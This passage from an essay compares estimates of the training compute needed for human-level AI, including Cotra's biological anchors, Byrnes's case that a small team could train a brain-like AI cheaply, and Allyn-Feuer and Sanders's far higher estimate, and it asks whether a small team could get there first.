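| 10^13 | 10^22 | 1/2,000 | 4 | $16,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 1/20 | 370 | $1.6 million |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times | 37,000 | $160 million |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 50,000 times | 370 million | $1.6 trillion |

A small team could afford the chips in the first two rows. It would need a rich backer for the third row, and for the last it would need about 18 times as many chips as the world had bought by the end of 2025.

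Small teams have trained models with as much compute as the second row lists. Olmo 3 and Trinity Large each took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, and neither model can do its developers' jobs. A small team can therefore get a lifetime's worth of compute, but nobody has a method that learns as much from it as a person does.

### Cotra's larger estimates

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used Carlsmith's figures to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. She tried several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. All her figures are for the methods of 2020.

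Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only a 5% chance of being the right one, and even then multiplied it by about 1,000. One reason was that AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read. At that rate, the training text for Llama 3.1 405B would take 5,200 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with some knowledge, such as a rough sense of faces or of how objects move, that an AI would have to learn or get from its developers. Finally, she thought that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have made a fortune from it. AlphaStar, a game-playing system from DeepMind, had used 10^23 FLOP, which cost only about $1 million.

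Her other anchors are far larger:

| Anchor | Compute, FLOP |
|---|---|
| A human lifetime, multiplied by 1,000 | 10^27 |
| A neural network about as powerful as a brain | 10^31 to 10^38 |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | about 10^33 |
| All of animal evolution | 10^41 |

The neural-network anchor assumes a model with about 3 × 10^14 parameters and extrapolates how much data it would need. The range is so wide because of what Cotra calls the horizon length, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. Predicting the next word takes about a second's worth of experience. Running a company might take years' worth, so the model would have to process millions of times as much experience for each example.

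The genome anchor uses the same reasoning with far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes. If a model runs at 10^16 FLOP per second and needs one example of five years for each parameter, training takes:

10^16 × 1.6 × 10^8 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 examples ≈ 10^33 FLOP

To estimate the computation done during evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time for 10^16 seconds, and that the average one was as simple as a tiny worm and computed 10^4 FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 450 billion years to do that much computation.

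Cotra thought this much compute was about 90% likely to be enough. Evolution used larger populations than necessary and its tests of fitness were noisy, so researchers can probably search more efficiently. But *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* questions whether the estimate is an upper limit on the compute needed, because animals evolved in a rich environment and the estimate leaves out the cost of simulating one.

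According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, most of Cotra's assumptions have held up well, but her central forecast of the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. Her larger anchors seem too high for much of the work that AI now does. If better methods have cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year since 2020, the lowest neural-network figure has fallen from 10^31 to about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. That is still 27 times the compute used to train Grok 4, yet models can already write most of a laboratory's code. Nobody yet knows whether the anchors are also too high for an AI that replaces researchers entirely.

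### Byrnes's case for a new kind of AI

Byrnes thinks a small team could succeed with a method that learns the way the brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it must fit in the genome. They also changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with brains built this way went on to invent farming, science and rockets.

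Steven Byrnes's estimates of compute are at the low end of Carlsmith's range. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one expensive gaming computer could run a human-level AI, once people had spent a few years making it efficient. Two years later he guessed that training one would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is what a brain running at 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second would use in a lifetime.

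Byrnes expects researchers to finish a training run in a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s. At 35% utilisation, the run would take about two months and cost about $32,000. He also says one gaming chip might do it in "many months", but the chip in his 2023 estimate would take over seven years at its peak speed, so he is either counting on even less compute or being optimistic about the time. This hardly matters for a small team, which could easily pay for ten H100s.

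He also expects very little work between the first impressive version and superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years over at most two years, about as much work as a small team needs to build a good open language model. *AI 2027* imagines millions of person-years for the same gap.

This is because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, but Byrnes thinks imitation stops helping once they have learned what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with board games. Most of the difficulty would therefore come before it could do anything impressive. After that, developers could make it larger and faster, or run many copies that share what they learn. If the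 developers got stuck, they could look for ideas in 100,000 neuroscience papers.

This rise could happen without recursive self-improvement. Byrnes expects that an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at almost everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short period.

Nobody knows the method Byrnes has in mind. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, and none has led to a program that does what the cortex does. Byrnes guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away but says it could take longer. So even if existing chips are enough, a team that started today would still have to discover the method.

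### Whether a small team would get there first

Even if such a method exists, its first version would probably be inefficient, so a leading laboratory could use it long before a small team could. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that, more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. If the first version needed 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime, or 10^27 FLOP, Fairwater Atlanta could train it in 90 days, but a team with 370 H100s would need almost 250 years.

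Byrnes replies that something would have to hold the new AI back for years after it became impressive, and he can't see what. The commenter answers that getting from a thousandth of the brain's efficiency to matching it could take a lot of research. The commenter also estimates, from DeepMind's Go programs, that going from a skilled human level to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If that also holds for a brain-like AI, a project that reached a skilled human level with 370 H100s would need 11,000 to 110,000 to go far beyond the best human.

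Another commenter doubts that the brain depends on a single insight. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so the brain may combine something like twenty inventions, each useful by itself. Researchers would then find them one at a time, and AI would improve gradually. This is a good argument, but it shows only that each invention helped some animal. A program with half of them might still be worse than a language model, as Byrnes expects, and then few people would notice it.

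The lifetime sum also leaves out the work of finding the method. Evolution did that search for people, but researchers would have to do their own. Even a simple method can be hard to find. The first commenter says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, though they took years of research to develop. Byrnes agrees and compares the search to an unsolved problem in mathematics.

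Searching takes experiments, and their price depends on the same uncertain figure. A hundred full-length trials would cost about $160 million at 10^24 FLOP each, or about $3.2 million at Byrnes's figure. Many trials could be much smaller, although small trials can mislead. The price is also falling. The first commenter expects the cost of a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP to drop from about $200,000 in 2025 to $30,000 five years later, so many more groups will be able to try. Even so, this commenter would put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at only about 20% if progress with present methods fizzled out.

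Byrnes's best reply to the comparisons with language models is that they measure the wrong method. If Llama 3.1 405B needed thousands of lifetimes of text, that may show only that language models learn inefficiently. He could be right, but then no existing AI system provides evidence for his figures, which he bases on the brain and his view of what it computes.

### A much higher estimate

At the other extreme, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. If that is right, a brain uses 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP over a lifetime, and neither a small team nor a leading laboratory could train an AI with the brain's efficiency on existing chips.

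The essay is about something more demanding than a self-improving AI. Its authors, one of whom worked at OpenAI, ask whether AI and robots will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiply the chances of ten steps:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.4%

Several of the steps, such as making cheap robots, greatly expanding chip production, and avoiding wars and pandemics, have little to do with a small team's project. The first three are relevant: somebody invents the algorithms (60%), finds a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), and gets the cost of running it to do one person's work below $25 an hour (16%). Their product is about 4%. The paper acknowledges that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a small number, but defends each step as necessary.

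Nobody can check the forecast before 2043, but some of its assumptions already look too pessimistic. If matching one person takes 10^20 FLOP per second, it would require 100,000 H100s at full speed, at $200,000 an hour. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested cost about $4 an hour and still beat experienced researchers' proposals. So for some research tasks, AI needs far less computing power than this estimate for the brain. That doesn't refute the essay, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for an AI that needs 10,000 times less than the brain. Such an AI, running on 10^16 FLOP per second, would need ten H100s at full speed, which at $2 an hour each would already cost less than $25 an hour.

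Their doubts about learning have proved more accurate. They argued that people learn many skills through years of successive feedback, and that AI would need new ways to do this in simulation or in parallel. Reinforcement learning has since done this for mathematics and programming, but the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested still lacked the judgement that researchers acquire over years.

### What the team could do with its AI

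If a small team found a method as efficient as the brain and trained an AI on 370 H100s, it could then use those chips to run about 370 AI researchers at human speed, assuming each chip performed 10^15 FLOP per second and had enough memory. That is comparable to the hundreds of people who worked on GPT-4.5, and the AIs would not need to sleep. But if half of the chips ran experiments, the team could run only 185 researchers, each with one chip for testing ideas.

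With the same method, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run 1.7 million such researchers. The small team would therefore keep its lead only while the method stayed secret, or if its AI improved so much in the first few months that more chips couldn't make up the difference. Byrnes thinks such rapid improvement is possible. He also thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI once the method became known.
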